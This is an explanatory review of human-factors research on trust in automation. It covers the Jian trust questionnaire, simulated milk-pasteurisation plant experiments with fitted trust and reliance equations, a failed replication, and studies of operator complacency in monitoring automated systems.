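The team first tried factor analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, on the 120 students' ratings. The groups made little sense. Two words can be equally close to trust without resembling each other, so the team used cluster analysis on the similarity ratings instead. This method joins the most similar words first, then merges the groups step by step into a tree, which the researcher cuts at a chosen level. The team chose a level that gave about as many groups as the factor analysis had, and wrote one statement for each group of words about trust in automation. Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

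| Statement | Words behind it | What the respondent rates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system is deceptive | deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat | The system |
| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | sneaky, steal | The system |
| I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output | mistrust, suspicion, distrust | Her attitude |
| I am wary of the system | beware | Her attitude |
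| The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome | cruel, harm | The system |
| I am confident in the system | assurance, confidence | Her attitude |
| The system provides security | security | The system |
| The system has integrity | honor, integrity | The system |
| The system is dependable | fidelity, loyalty | The system |
| The system is reliable | honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love | The system |
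| I can trust the system | entrust | Her attitude |
| I am familiar with the system | familiarity | Her experience |

The last column is an interpretation, not part of the scale. On this reading, seven of the twelve statements concern perceived trustworthiness and only four concern an attitude. A pump operator who scores high may therefore be reporting mostly that she considers the pump trustworthy.

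Turning the words into statements also seems to have taken a good deal of judgement, since "love" was one of the words behind "The system is reliable". George Mason University's scale database (2025), which checks scales against a list of good practice, gives the Jian scale 6 points out of 13 (46 per cent). Its reviewers found no definition of trust in the paper and no test of the scale's reliability or validity. They also could not tell whether anyone had tried out the final statements, since the participants had rated only words.

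None of the participants operated a machine, so these studies give evidence about the words people associate with trust but not about its causes or effects. Jian and colleagues said the scale still needed validation. They proposed an experiment in which an automated system gets worse, and expected people to rely on it less and rate it lower.

Testing a trust scale by whether ratings and reliance fall together assumes that trust affects use. If both fell, that would be encouraging. If ratings fell and reliance did not, one researcher might conclude that the scale fails to measure trust, and another that the scale works but trust had no effect on use in that task. To decide between these explanations, they would need evidence for the scale that did not depend on reliance.

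### Whether trust and distrust are opposites

Jian and colleagues compared each word's average rating for trust with its average rating for distrust. The correlations were −0.96 for trust in general and −0.95 for both trust between people and trust in automation. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension and that a single scale can therefore measure both.

These correlations are across words, not across people. "Honesty", for instance, has a high average rating from the people who rated trust and a low one from a different group who rated distrust. Words close in meaning to trust are therefore far in meaning from distrust. But since nobody rated both, the correlations do not show whether a person who trusts a particular system more also distrusts it less. Someone who finds a navigation app very reliable but suspects it of selling her location would agree both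 that it is reliable and that it behaves in an underhanded manner, even though the first description indicates trust and the second distrust.

When people rate a system instead of words, their answers tend to form two groups. McGrath and colleagues found one factor for the favourable statements and another for most of the unfavourable ones, with "I am wary of the system" related to both. In their second study, the model fitted better when this statement was grouped with the unfavourable ones. They report that Spain and colleagues (2008) and Perrig and colleagues (2023) found a similar structure. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version*, with samples of 310 and 508 Chinese adults, also found that two factors fitted best.

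The two factors may not reflect two separate attitudes. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and others avoid the ends of a scale. These habits make answers to the favourable statements resemble each other, and do the same for the unfavourable ones, even if each person has a single opinion of the system. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that reverse-scored items may have produced the split. "The system has integrity" is about honesty, so if content divided the items, it might have been grouped with "The system is deceptive". It was grouped with the other favourable statements, which also suggests that the split came from the wording.

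Trust and distrust are less strongly opposed in people than in Jian's words. *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* reports a correlation of −0.79 between separate trust and distrust items. The two measures therefore share about 62 per cent of their variation (the square of the correlation), compared with about 90 per cent for Jian's words. This is still strong opposition, but it leaves room for a system that people both trust and distrust.

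A later factor analysis in the journal *Human Factors* also separated trust from distrust in the Jian scale. It found that the scale was only weakly related to one that Chancey and colleagues used in 2017 to test whether reliability affects use through trust. Chancey's items follow three grounds for trust from Lee and See's review: what the automation does, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. None of these corresponds closely to the Jian statements about deceit and harm. Two experiments could therefore reach different conclusions about "trust" because they used different scales.

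### Bias, validation and a shorter scale

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original Jian scale skews towards positive ratings. They also found at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. One possible source of bias is the order of the statements, since the printed form lists the five unfavourable ones before the seven favourable ones. After rejecting the unfavourable statements about a pump controller, for example, a respondent may rate it more generously on the favourable ones.

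If the bias raised every score by the same amount, an experimenter could still compare trust in a sound controller with trust in a faulty one. The bias would be a bigger problem for judging calibration, because a researcher might take an average of 5.5 out of 7 as a sign that operators trust a controller too much when the high score could be a result of the questionnaire's bias.

McGrath and colleagues validated the scale more fully in two studies of 270 participants each. Every participant read about one AI application. For example, some read about a virtual assistant that had recommended a good phone plan, while others read that it had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data, which the customer could not leave for six months. The second study varied honesty instead. In one case, the assistant listed sponsored plans first without saying so. In every comparison, participants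 rated their trust in the better system higher, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations.

The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, so the differences in description caused the differences in ratings. This is good evidence that the scale responds to trustworthiness, but weaker evidence that it measures trust as an attitude. Anyone who has just read that an assistant chose a bad plan will presumably rate it as less reliable, much as she would answer a comprehension question about the description.

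Trust scores also predicted whether people intended to use the application. Together with age, gender, education, general attitudes and the version people had read, they accounted for at least 70 per cent of the variation in intentions. But participants did not use the application, and McGrath and colleagues caution that people do not always act as they intend. The trust and intention questions also overlap somewhat. "I can trust the system" correlated at 0.81 to 0.92 with the intention items, which included "I would follow the system's recommendation", and participants may have seen little difference between these two statements.

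Twelve items are too many to answer repeatedly during a task, so the team also made a three-item version with the statements about confidence, reliability and trust. The statement about familiarity, which the seven students had linked only weakly to trust, had the lowest correlation with the rest of the scale, at 0.33 to 0.39.

In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, half of the participants answered the long version and half the short one:

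| What the description varied | Version | Average for the worse system | Average for the better system | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 12 items | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.60 |
| Performance | 3 items | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.56 |
| Honesty | 12 items | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.60 |
| Honesty | 3 items | 2.92 | 5.30 | 2.38 |

The short scale gave a wider gap both times. A plausible reason is that people who have heard about a bad phone plan lose confidence in the assistant without deciding that it is deceptive, so the items about deceit keep its score higher on the long scale. This explanation fits the studies of honesty less well. The short scale has no item about honesty, but its scores still fell sharply for the dishonest assistant, perhaps because people who feel cheated rate a system lower on every item.

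McGrath and colleagues used four criteria to choose the three items, one of which was how well an item correlated with the intention to use the system. Such a scale should predict intentions well, and it did in new samples, so it is useful for forecasting. The selection method is a drawback for testing whether trust causes use, because an item can predict use by reflecting perceived reliability or by being close to a question about use. Selecting the best predictors does not rule out either possibility.

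### Which measure can test which link

Researchers can record physiological measures such as heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements continuously without interrupting the operator, and she has less control over them than over her answers to a questionnaire. But these measures are hard to interpret. An operator's skin conductance may rise because she distrusts the controller, because an alarm has startled her, or because she has too much to do. To show that a signal reflects trust, researchers have to compare it with another measure of trust, usually a questionnaire, so any faults in the questionnaire also affect the result.

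| Measure | Do system characteristics affect trust? | Does trust affect use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | Testable, provided the items capture more than whether people noticed the change in the system | Testable, with a separate record of use |
| Behaviour | Not testable if the behaviour is reliance, which shows only an effect on use | Not testable if the same behaviour counts as both trust and use |
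| Physiology | Testable once researchers have separated trust from arousal and workload | Testable on the same condition, with a separate record of use |

Even with good measures, it is harder to show that trust affects how operators use automation than to show that system characteristics affect trust. Experimenters cannot assign trust at random as they can assign faults to a pump. They can only change something that should affect trust, such as what operators are told about the controller, and then check that the change did not affect behaviour in some other way. This requires at least repeated trust ratings and an independent log of how each operator used the switch, both of which simulated plants could supply.

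## Simulated plants in which operators could switch to manual control

Neville Moray worked on two series of experiments with simulated milk pasteurisation plants, one with Muir and one with John Lee. Muir and Moray tested their operators in 1989 but did not publish the work until 1996, four years after Lee and Moray's first paper. In both series, operators chose between automatic and manual control and repeatedly rated their trust, while the researchers decided when the plant would malfunction.

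### How the plant worked

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt Muir and Moray's plant in software to repeat their work. The operator sees a diagram of the plant on a screen. Milk flows from a main vat through a pump and a heater to a three-way valve. The valve sends milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius to the output vat, cooler milk back to the main vat, and hotter milk, which has burnt, to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible while keeping about 500 litres in the main vat. If the main vat runs dry, the plant shuts down.

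The operator always sets the flow and temperature of the heater's steam by hand, but she can choose how to run the pump. In automatic mode, the pump matches the rate at which raw milk enters the plant. In manual mode, she changes the pump's rate by typing in a new one. Operators of Lee and Moray's plant had more choices, since they could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

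In the experiment that Jieun Lee later repeated, Muir and Moray simulated a pump whose control and display could each be accurate, wrong by a constant amount, or wrong by a varying amount. These combinations give nine plants, only one of which has no fault.

In the rebuilt version, a pump with a constant control error delivers 10 per cent more than the operator or the controller requests. A pump with a variable error delivers a random amount that averages the amount requested, with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. If the request is 20 litres a second, the first pump delivers 22 and the second usually delivers between 19.2 and 20.8. The display errors are similar but change only the number on the screen. Jieun Lee told participants that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some plants, but not which plants had which problem.

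After each run, participants answered nine questions by marking 100-millimetre lines. One question was about their overall trust in the pump, and others were about its competence, predictability and the rest of Muir's concepts.

Lee and Moray scheduled their faults differently. According to Dekarske and colleagues, a pump failed in one trial on one day and in every trial on another. This schedule lets researchers see how trust recovers after a single failure and how it changes when a fault persists.

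### What lowered trust in Muir and Moray's experiments

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Errors in either the display or the control were enough to lower trust. This is good evidence that system characteristics affect trust, because the experimenters decided which plants had faults, so differences in trust could hardly have caused them.

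Even faults that did not reduce the plant's milk output affected operators' trust, which suggests that trust was more than an estimate of how much milk the plant would produce. Operators may have taken these faults as a sign of what else could go wrong. That would be sensible, since a pump with a faulty display might later develop a faulty motor.

Wang and Pinto also conclude from these experiments that trust has several levels, and possibly a continuous range. A fault can therefore lower an operator's trust in a pump but leave her with enough trust to keep it on automatic.

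When operators distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of the same component less, but their distrust did not spread to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. For example, an operator who finds that a pump's display is wrong may begin to doubt the pump's control as well, but not the valve. This makes it less likely that the ratings only reflected mood, because an operator who was annoyed after a bad run would probably have rated everything lower.

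Muir and Moray report that trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions. According to Jieun Lee, trust tended to grow from run to run when the pump's control was accurate or had a constant error, but not when the error varied. Operators can learn to correct for a constant error. If a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much, an operator who wants 20 litres a second can ask for 18.2. She cannot correct for a random error in this way, even with experience.

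The finding that trust ratings depended mainly on perceived competence has weaker support, because the experimenters controlled the faults but not how competent operators thought the pump was. They compared ratings of competence with ratings of trust, so operators may have considered the pump competent because they already trusted it, rather than the other way around.

### Trust, use and monitoring

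Muir and Moray's evidence that trust causes use is also a correlation, a high positive one between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. However, according to Jieun Lee, the pump was on automatic for an average of only 11.67 per cent of the time.

Operators in the rebuilt plant rated a pump at the end of a run, after they had made their choices between automatic and manual control. An operator might therefore give a high rating because she has just used the automatic mode and seen it work. Comparing her rating after one run with her choices in the next is a better test of whether trust leads to use.

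Muir and Moray also found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Trust could therefore affect operators' behaviour even when it did not change whether they used automatic or manual control. For example, two operators might both leave a pump on automatic for a whole shift, one checking the flow every minute and the other every half hour. Their control settings would be identical, but the second operator would be slower to notice a fault. Her trust might therefore stay high, which would lead her to keep checking rarely. Gao and Lee later built this loop into a model.

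Trust was also associated with use in other simulated plants. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared automation with human partners in equivalent process-control tasks. In its first experiment, trust was related to the allocation of tasks in the same general way for both kinds of partner, but less strongly for human partners. This partly supports the analogy with human relationships that Sheridan and Muir built on. It also suggests that people decide whether to delegate to a colleague partly on other grounds, such as politeness or who will take the blame.

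### Lee and Moray's equation for trust

Lee and Moray used a regression to identify what caused changes in trust, and then analysed how those changes unfolded over time. John Lee's dissertation reports that the effects of both temporary and continuous faults were spread over several trials. Lee and Moray therefore fitted a time-series model, in which trust in one trial depends partly on what happened in the previous trial.

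Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the fitted coefficients. With the products multiplied out and rounded, the equation is:

trustₜ = 0.570 trustₜ₋₁ − 0.740 faultₜ + 0.296 faultₜ₋₁ + 0.062 performanceₜ − 0.013 performanceₜ₋₁

The subscript t means the current trial and t−1 the previous one. Lee and Moray's model also has a random error term, which this version leaves out. Trust runs from 1 to 10. Performance is a percentage, from 0 to 100, of the best the system could do. The fault variable is 0 when there is no fault, and 1, 2, 3 or 4 for faults that average 15, 20, 30 or 35 per cent of the pump rate.

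Each term has a plain meaning:

- 0.570 trustₜ₋₁ is trust carried over from the previous trial. If an operator's trust was one point lower last time, it will be 0.57 points lower this time, other things being equal.
- −0.740 faultₜ is the immediate loss of trust from a fault. A fault of size 3 costs 2.22 points.
- 0.296 faultₜ₋₁ gives some of this loss back one trial later.
- 0.062 performanceₜ is the effect of current output. Ten percentage points of performance are worth 0.62 points of trust.
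- −0.013 performanceₜ₋₁ is a small correction, because the previous trial's performance already affects the trust carried over from it.

Suppose a plant has been running without faults at 80 per cent of its best performance. According to the equation, trust will have settled at 9.11. A pump then develops a fault of size 3 for one trial, and performance drops to 70 per cent. On the next trial, both the pump and performance return to normal. The table shows how the terms add up, with small differences due to rounding.

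| Trial | Carried over | Fault now | Fault last trial | Performance now | Performance last trial | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the fault | 5.19 | 0 | 0 | 4.96 | −1.04 | 9.11 |
| During the fault | 5.19 | −2.22 | 0 | 4.34 | −1.04 | 6.27 |
| First trial after | 3.58 | 0 | 0.89 | 4.96 | −0.91 | 8.51 |
| Second trial after | 4.85 | 0 | 0 | 4.96 | −1.04 | 8.77 |
| Third trial after | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.96 | −1.04 | 8.92 |
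| Fourth trial after | 5.08 | 0 | 0 | 4.96 | −1.04 | 9.00 |

The fault lowers trust by 2.84 points at once, of which 2.22 come from the fault itself and 0.62 from the lost output. Most of the lost trust returns on the first trial after the repair, because part of the loss is added back in the equation once the fault has passed. Trust is then still 0.60 points below its old level. After each further trial, 57 per cent of the gap remains, so it shrinks to 0.34, 0.20 and 0.11. This later recovery is slow because the operator's trust depends partly on her earlier trust, which the fault lowered.

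*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites Lee and Moray, among others, for the conclusion that failures change trust much more than successes do. The worked example is consistent with this in one respect, since four good trials do not quite restore the trust lost in a single bad one.

If the fault continues and performance stays at 70, the equation predicts that trust will fall further, from 6.27 to 5.67 and then 5.33, toward about 4.9. Jieun Lee describes a different pattern in Lee and Moray's experiment, in which trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and could then recover somewhat while the fault continued. The equation can also produce this pattern if operators learn to cope. If performance falls to 50 on the first faulty trial and then returns to 80 with the pump still faulty, trust drops to 5.03, then rises to 5.85 and 5.92.

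The equation includes only one previous trial. Moray explained to Raeth and Reising that this was a result, not an assumption, because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Older faults still affect operators' trust, though less with each trial, because trust on the previous trial already reflects them.

Some features of the equation limit its use. The fault codes are equally spaced but the fault sizes are not, so an increase from 15 to 20 per cent counts as much as one from 20 to 30. Sustained performance above about 88 per cent without faults would push predicted trust past 10, the top of the scale. Lee and Moray's data also did not include a pump that failed completely. Raeth and Reising wanted to apply the equation to fighter pilots, whose equipment can fail completely, so they had to make up a code of 5 for a 100 per cent fault. Lee suggested that code 5 would more likely correspond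 to a 45 per cent fault.

Lee and Moray's experiment supports a causal reading of the fault coefficient better than one of the performance coefficient, because they chose when the pump failed but not how well the plant performed. Performance depended on the operator as well as the automation. An operator who sets the steam badly will burn milk even if every controller works properly. If her output and trust both fall, the lower output may have reduced her trust, or a distraction may have affected both.

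Trust is the outcome in this equation, as it is in Muir's, but this equation has numbers where Muir's has unknown parameters. It does not include operators' use of the automation, so Lee and Moray needed a second model to explain when operators switched to manual control.

### Trust minus self-confidence

In their 1992 paper, Lee and Moray examined how operators responded to faults and suggested that the choice between automatic and manual control depended on both trust in the automatic controller and self-confidence in manual control. They tested this in later experiments, reported in a 1994 paper and in Lee's dissertation. Operators again ran the pasteurisation plant, but this time they rated their self-confidence as well as their trust.

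Use followed the difference between the two ratings. In outline, the model is:

useₜ = a · useₜ₋₁ + b · (trustₜ − self-confidenceₜ) + c · bias + error

Use is the percentage of time that a controller is on automatic. Bias is an individual operator's constant tendency towards automatic or manual control. The researchers estimated the coefficients a, b and c from the data.

Suppose two operators both rate their trust in a pump controller at 7, but one rates her self-confidence at 4 and the other at 9. Trust minus self-confidence is +3 for the first and −2 for the second, so the model predicts that the first will use automatic control more. It also predicts that an operator will use the automation less as she gets better at manual control, even if her trust in it doesn't change.

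The term with previous use represents inertia, meaning that operators tend to carry on with whatever they were doing. In an invented example, a is 0.7, b is 6, and the operator's bias adds 15 points. If her trust exceeds her self-confidence by 2, her use settles at 90 per cent. A fault then lowers her trust by 4 points, so the difference becomes −2. Her use drops to 66 per cent on the next trial, then to 49 and 37, and continues towards 10. A researcher who looked only at the first trial after the fault would see that she left the controller on automatic for two thirds of the time despite her low trust, and might wrongly conclude that trust had little effect on her use.

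For each of the three automatic controllers, the model explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variance in use. In a further experiment, John Lee found that it also described use under different fault conditions, which is a stronger test than fitting the data used to build it. The individual biases in the model corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

These figures are high, but they do not measure how much trust contributes, because the model also includes previous use and individual bias, which could account for much of its predictive power. For example, if an operator never switches between automatic and manual control, her use on the last trial perfectly predicts her use on this one, whatever she thinks of the controller. Measuring what trust and self-confidence add would require comparing the full model with one that contains only previous use and bias.

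In his last experiment, John Lee studied where operators got their information. Operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it, as Muir and Moray had found. Lee also found that certain sequences of consulting information were associated with poor performance.

### A replication thirty years later

Muir and Moray found that faith was the best predictor of operators' overall trust early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. This was the reverse of the order Muir had expected, based on the stages of trust that Rempel and his colleagues had proposed for couples. Many later papers cited the result as evidence that people trust a new machine on faith at first.

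Jieun Lee tested it in 2018 with 12 male students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan. They trained for at least eight sessions, until they scored above 80 per cent on four runs in a row, and then operated all nine versions of the plant. Jieun Lee excluded the data of three students who let the plant crash during the experiment. This left nine students, one fewer than the sample-size calculation done beforehand had called for.

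Dependability predicted overall trust best at every stage. The table shows the proportion of variation in overall trust that each rating accounted for on its own.

| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After first using the automatic pump | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| First training session | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Last training session | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Plant without faults | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

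Jieun Lee and colleagues published the study as a journal article in 2021. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, lists it as the only replication of Muir and Moray's work and records the outcome as "failed". Long, Lee and colleagues then tried again with a reprogrammed plant in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2020), but neither of their two experiments supported Muir's original order or the reverse one.

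The failure to find faith is a solid result, but the finding on dependability may reveal little about trust. Counting on a pump to do its job is so close to trusting it that participants might have given nearly the same answer to both questions, and a figure of about 0.90 would be expected if they did. The question about faith concerned future states of the system and required a different and harder judgement.

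The replication also contradicted Muir and Moray about competence, since responsibility predicted trust better than competence did in eight of the nine plants. This conflict is smaller than it sounds. The question about responsibility was whether the pump did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk in the system, which has little to do with duty or good faith. Participants' answers about competence and responsibility correlated at 0.79, so both questions probably measured how well the pump seemed to work.

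Faults had a weaker effect on trust than in Muir and Moray's original experiment. Participants trusted the pump less when its display had a variable error, rating it 74.9 out of 100 on average, compared with 83.0 when the display was accurate. Errors in control had no significant overall effect, perhaps because participants did not see them clearly. Nine of the twelve knew something was wrong in some plants but could not tell control errors from display errors. Jieun Lee set the pump's default rate at 20 litres a second, whereas the screen in Muir and Moray's paper shows a rate of 80. An error of 10 per cent is 2 litres a second at the lower rate and 8 at the higher one, so Muir and Moray's operators may have found the same fault much easier to spot.

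### Why the later operators used automation more

The two studies differed most in how much participants used the automation. Jieun Lee's participants had the pump on automatic for 63.9 per cent of the time, against 11.67 per cent in the original study. The thesis reports an effect size of 23.67 standard deviations for this difference, but that figure appears to come from comparing the averages of the nine plants, which hardly varied. Individual participants varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. By that measure, the difference is a little over one standard deviation, which is still large but much less certain with so few participants.

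Jieun Lee suggests that people in 2018 were more used to automation than people in 1989. This is plausible. In a later experiment in the same thesis, engineering students of both sexes also used automatic control more than Muir and Moray's participants had, which makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one group of young men. But that experiment again used the rebuilt plant and Japanese students, so it doesn't separate the effect of the era from those of the country and the software.

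Culture is another possible explanation for the difference, but it seems an unlikely one. Jieun Lee cites research in which Japanese participants had lower general trust in other people than Americans did. If this carried over to machines, Japanese participants should use the automatic pump less, not more.

A third explanation is that the rebuilt plant was hard to run by hand. In interviews, participants said they found the task challenging and expected better scores from the automatic mode. They also scored lower than the original operators. If the difficulty reduced their self-confidence, Lee and Moray's model would predict more automatic control without any increase in trust. This explanation fits the interviews best, but the study could not test it directly because it did not measure self-confidence.

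One result did match the direction of the original finding. Trust correlated positively with use of the automatic pump (0.31) and negatively with the number of manual adjustments (−0.48). The first correlation is much weaker than the "high" correlation that Muir and Moray reported, and means that trust accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in use.

Even this figure needs care, because its 324 pairs of measurements come from only nine people, each of whom completed four runs in each of nine plants. Three people used only manual control and another three used only the automatic pump, so their trust could change from one plant to the next while their use stayed the same. These six contribute to the correlation only through differences between people. The thesis reports that the automatic group trusted the pump significantly more than the manual group, but its reported p-values are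 above 0.4, and a two-sided comparison of ranks between two groups of three cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

### What researchers can infer when they set only the faults

Even if a fault changes both trust and use, the loss of trust may not have caused the change in use. In a hypothetical example, twenty operators meet the same pump fault. Twelve notice that the pump is wasting milk, switch to manual and lower their trust ratings from 8 to 5. The other eight notice nothing, leave the pump on automatic and keep their ratings at 8. Trust and use of the automatic setting are perfectly correlated, yet the twelve may have switched to save the milk and not because their trust fell. Comparing only operators who had the same fault does not solve this problem, because they differ in whether they noticed it.

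Using trust ratings from one trial to predict use in the next would rule out later use as the cause of the earlier rating. But a fault could still have affected both, since an operator who noticed it may remember it in the next trial. Lee and Moray's measure of self-confidence helps somewhat more. If two operators have both noticed the fault and only the less self-confident one stays on automatic, the fault alone did not determine what they did. But the researchers measured self-confidence, like trust, rather than assigning it, and more self-confident operators may also be more skilled or understand the plant better.

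Display errors come closest to separating the effect of trust from the other effects of a fault. An operator needs the displayed rate to set the pump only in manual mode, so a faulty display is a practical reason to stay on automatic. If she switches to manual because of the fault, lower trust is a likely explanation. In Jieun Lee's data, trust was 8 points lower with a variable display error than with an accurate display, but time on automatic was only slightly lower, at 63.4 per cent instead of 65.4. However, six of the nine participants never changed mode, so only three could have shown an effect of trust on use.

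## Experiments with monitoring tasks, alarms and decision aids

Operators of the simulated plants could respond to a fault by switching a pump to manual control. In other experiments, people decide how often to check gauges that automation also monitors, whether to act on an alarm, or whether to accept a program's advice. The researcher sets how often the automation is wrong and, in many cases, which errors it makes. Some of the best-known experiments of this kind did not measure trust, so they can show only how reliability affects behaviour.

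### Monitoring automation of constant or variable reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction that the automation missed.

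*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 24 adults, apparently the first of the paper's two. Participants watched four gauges with moving pointers, and 16 malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key.

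The automation detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, participants with variable automation detected 82 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those with constant automation detected 33 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block but did in all the later ones. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the variable group.

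The gap looks smaller when the detections of person and machine are combined. In both groups, the automation detected an average of 11.5 of the 16 malfunctions per block, leaving 4.5 for the participant. At the average detection rates, the variable group would catch 3.7 of these, for a total of 15.2, and the constant group would catch 1.5, for a total of 13.0. The difference of about two malfunctions per block could still matter in a real cockpit.

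These results show that the consistency of automation affects how well people monitor it. The researchers recorded detection, response times and performance on the other tasks, but not trust, so the experiment did not test whether consistency affects trust or whether trust affects monitoring.

### Why researchers read complacency as excess trust

Researchers often describe complacency as too much trust, partly because of how they define it. A NASA manual for classifying aviation incidents, quoted by Parasuraman and colleagues, describes it as "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". This definition includes both a behaviour, non-vigilance, and its cause, trusting the system more than is justified. A researcher who calls poor monitoring complacency therefore implies that excess trust caused it, whether or not anyone checked.

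Parasuraman's team also theorized that such an attitude could form through what the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment", a mindset that a person acquires on first meeting a device and that later encounters of the same kind reinforce. Automation that performs the same way in every block would reinforce this mindset, whereas automation whose performance keeps changing would leave the operator more open-minded. This fits Muir's view that early trust rests on predictability, since automation that misses 7 malfunctions in every block is at least predictable.

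But several results fit poorly with the idea that participants trusted the automation too much. One is that, within the constant group, the automation's reliability made no significant difference to how well participants monitored it. Those whose automation missed 7 of 16 malfunctions had much more reason to distrust it than those whose automation missed 2, yet they monitored it about equally badly. This evidence is weak, because there were only about six people at each level of reliability, and with 2 misses per block a person's detection rate for a block could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

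The second experiment in the 1993 paper is a bigger problem for the trust explanation. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. If constant reliability had simply convinced people that they didn't need to check the gauges, it should have done so here too. Trust might affect monitoring only when people are busy, because checking the gauges then takes time from other tasks. That is reasonable, but it makes the competition between tasks as important as trust.

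The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the monitoring task would be automated, but warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. A participant who rarely looked at the gauges may have been following the instruction to focus on the other tasks.

The constant group was no better at tracking or fuel management than the variable group, although participants who neglect the gauges because they trust the automation too much should have more attention left for those tasks. MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes another experiment in which 40 undergraduates did similar tasks. Those who scored high on a complacency questionnaire were worse at both monitoring and tracking by hand. Complacency scores correlated at 0.60 with a scale of proneness to boredom and at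 0.71 with one of everyday mental lapses. This looks more like a general difficulty in paying attention than too much trust in automation.

People do not always watch less reliable automation more closely. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants supervised automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 per cent reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly equally among the displays, and they detected failures about equally well at each level of reliability. A heavier workload made detection worse. Participants may not have learned which display was least reliable, or they may have known but not changed where they looked.

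Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, made attention central to explaining complacency. They concluded that complacency results from characteristics of the person, the situation and the automation in combination. Trust can be part of this explanation, but poor monitoring alone does not show that trust was involved.

### How often an operator should look

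A low detection rate may not mean that people monitored badly. If every look at a gauge takes time from another task, the best strategy may involve missing some failures. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) therefore compared people's monitoring with an optimal sampling rate, which is how often they ought to look. Only someone who looks less often than the optimal rate could be complacent.

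Suppose, in a simplified version of the flight simulation, that one glance takes in all four gauges and a failure is visible for ten seconds. A participant who looks every 10 seconds will catch every failure. One who looks every 30 seconds will catch a third of them, as the constant group did, and one who looks every 12 seconds will catch 83 per cent, about the same as the variable group. The large difference in detection could therefore correspond to a glance every 12 seconds instead of every 30.

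Whether looking every 30 seconds is too seldom depends on how the harm of missing a malfunction compares with the distraction of looking. Suppose that missing one malfunction does as much harm as the distraction of 20 glances. Looking every 10 seconds takes six glances a minute. If the automation misses 2 malfunctions in ten minutes, never looking does only as much harm as four glances a minute, so the participant should ignore the gauges, even though her detection rate would be zero. If the automation misses 7, never looking does as much harm as 14 glances a minute, and she should look every 10 seconds.

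Now suppose a missed failure is as bad as 50 glances. Never looking is then as bad as making 10 glances a minute with the more reliable automation and 35 with the less reliable. Looking every 10 seconds is better in both cases, so the best strategy doesn't depend on which automation the operator has.

Bagheri and Jamieson's model likewise implied that the best strategy for the flight simulation was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied it to data from an earlier experiment, participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, which agrees with the findings of Parasuraman's team. But these participants became more efficient over time, whereas people who are growing complacent should become less so.

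This objection is convincing as a point about method, because a detection rate cannot show how much monitoring was appropriate. The trend over time is less decisive, because participants were also learning to divide their time among three tasks, and their improvement with practice could have hidden growing complacency. They could also have trusted the automation too much at first and slowly come to trust it less.

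Bailey and Scerbo (2007) measured trust and found that people who trusted automation more tended to monitor it less effectively. Trust may make people check less, but it could also be that poor monitors notice fewer failures and so have less reason to distrust the system. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Merritt and colleagues in which trust did not predict how well people detected automation failures.

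### Students and pilots who could turn automation off

Participants in the monitoring experiments could not turn the automation off. In experiments that followed his 1989 model of reliance, Riley let people choose whether to use it. Students, and later airline pilots, had one task that they always did by hand and a computer task that they could do themselves or leave to automation. The automation sometimes failed and later recovered.

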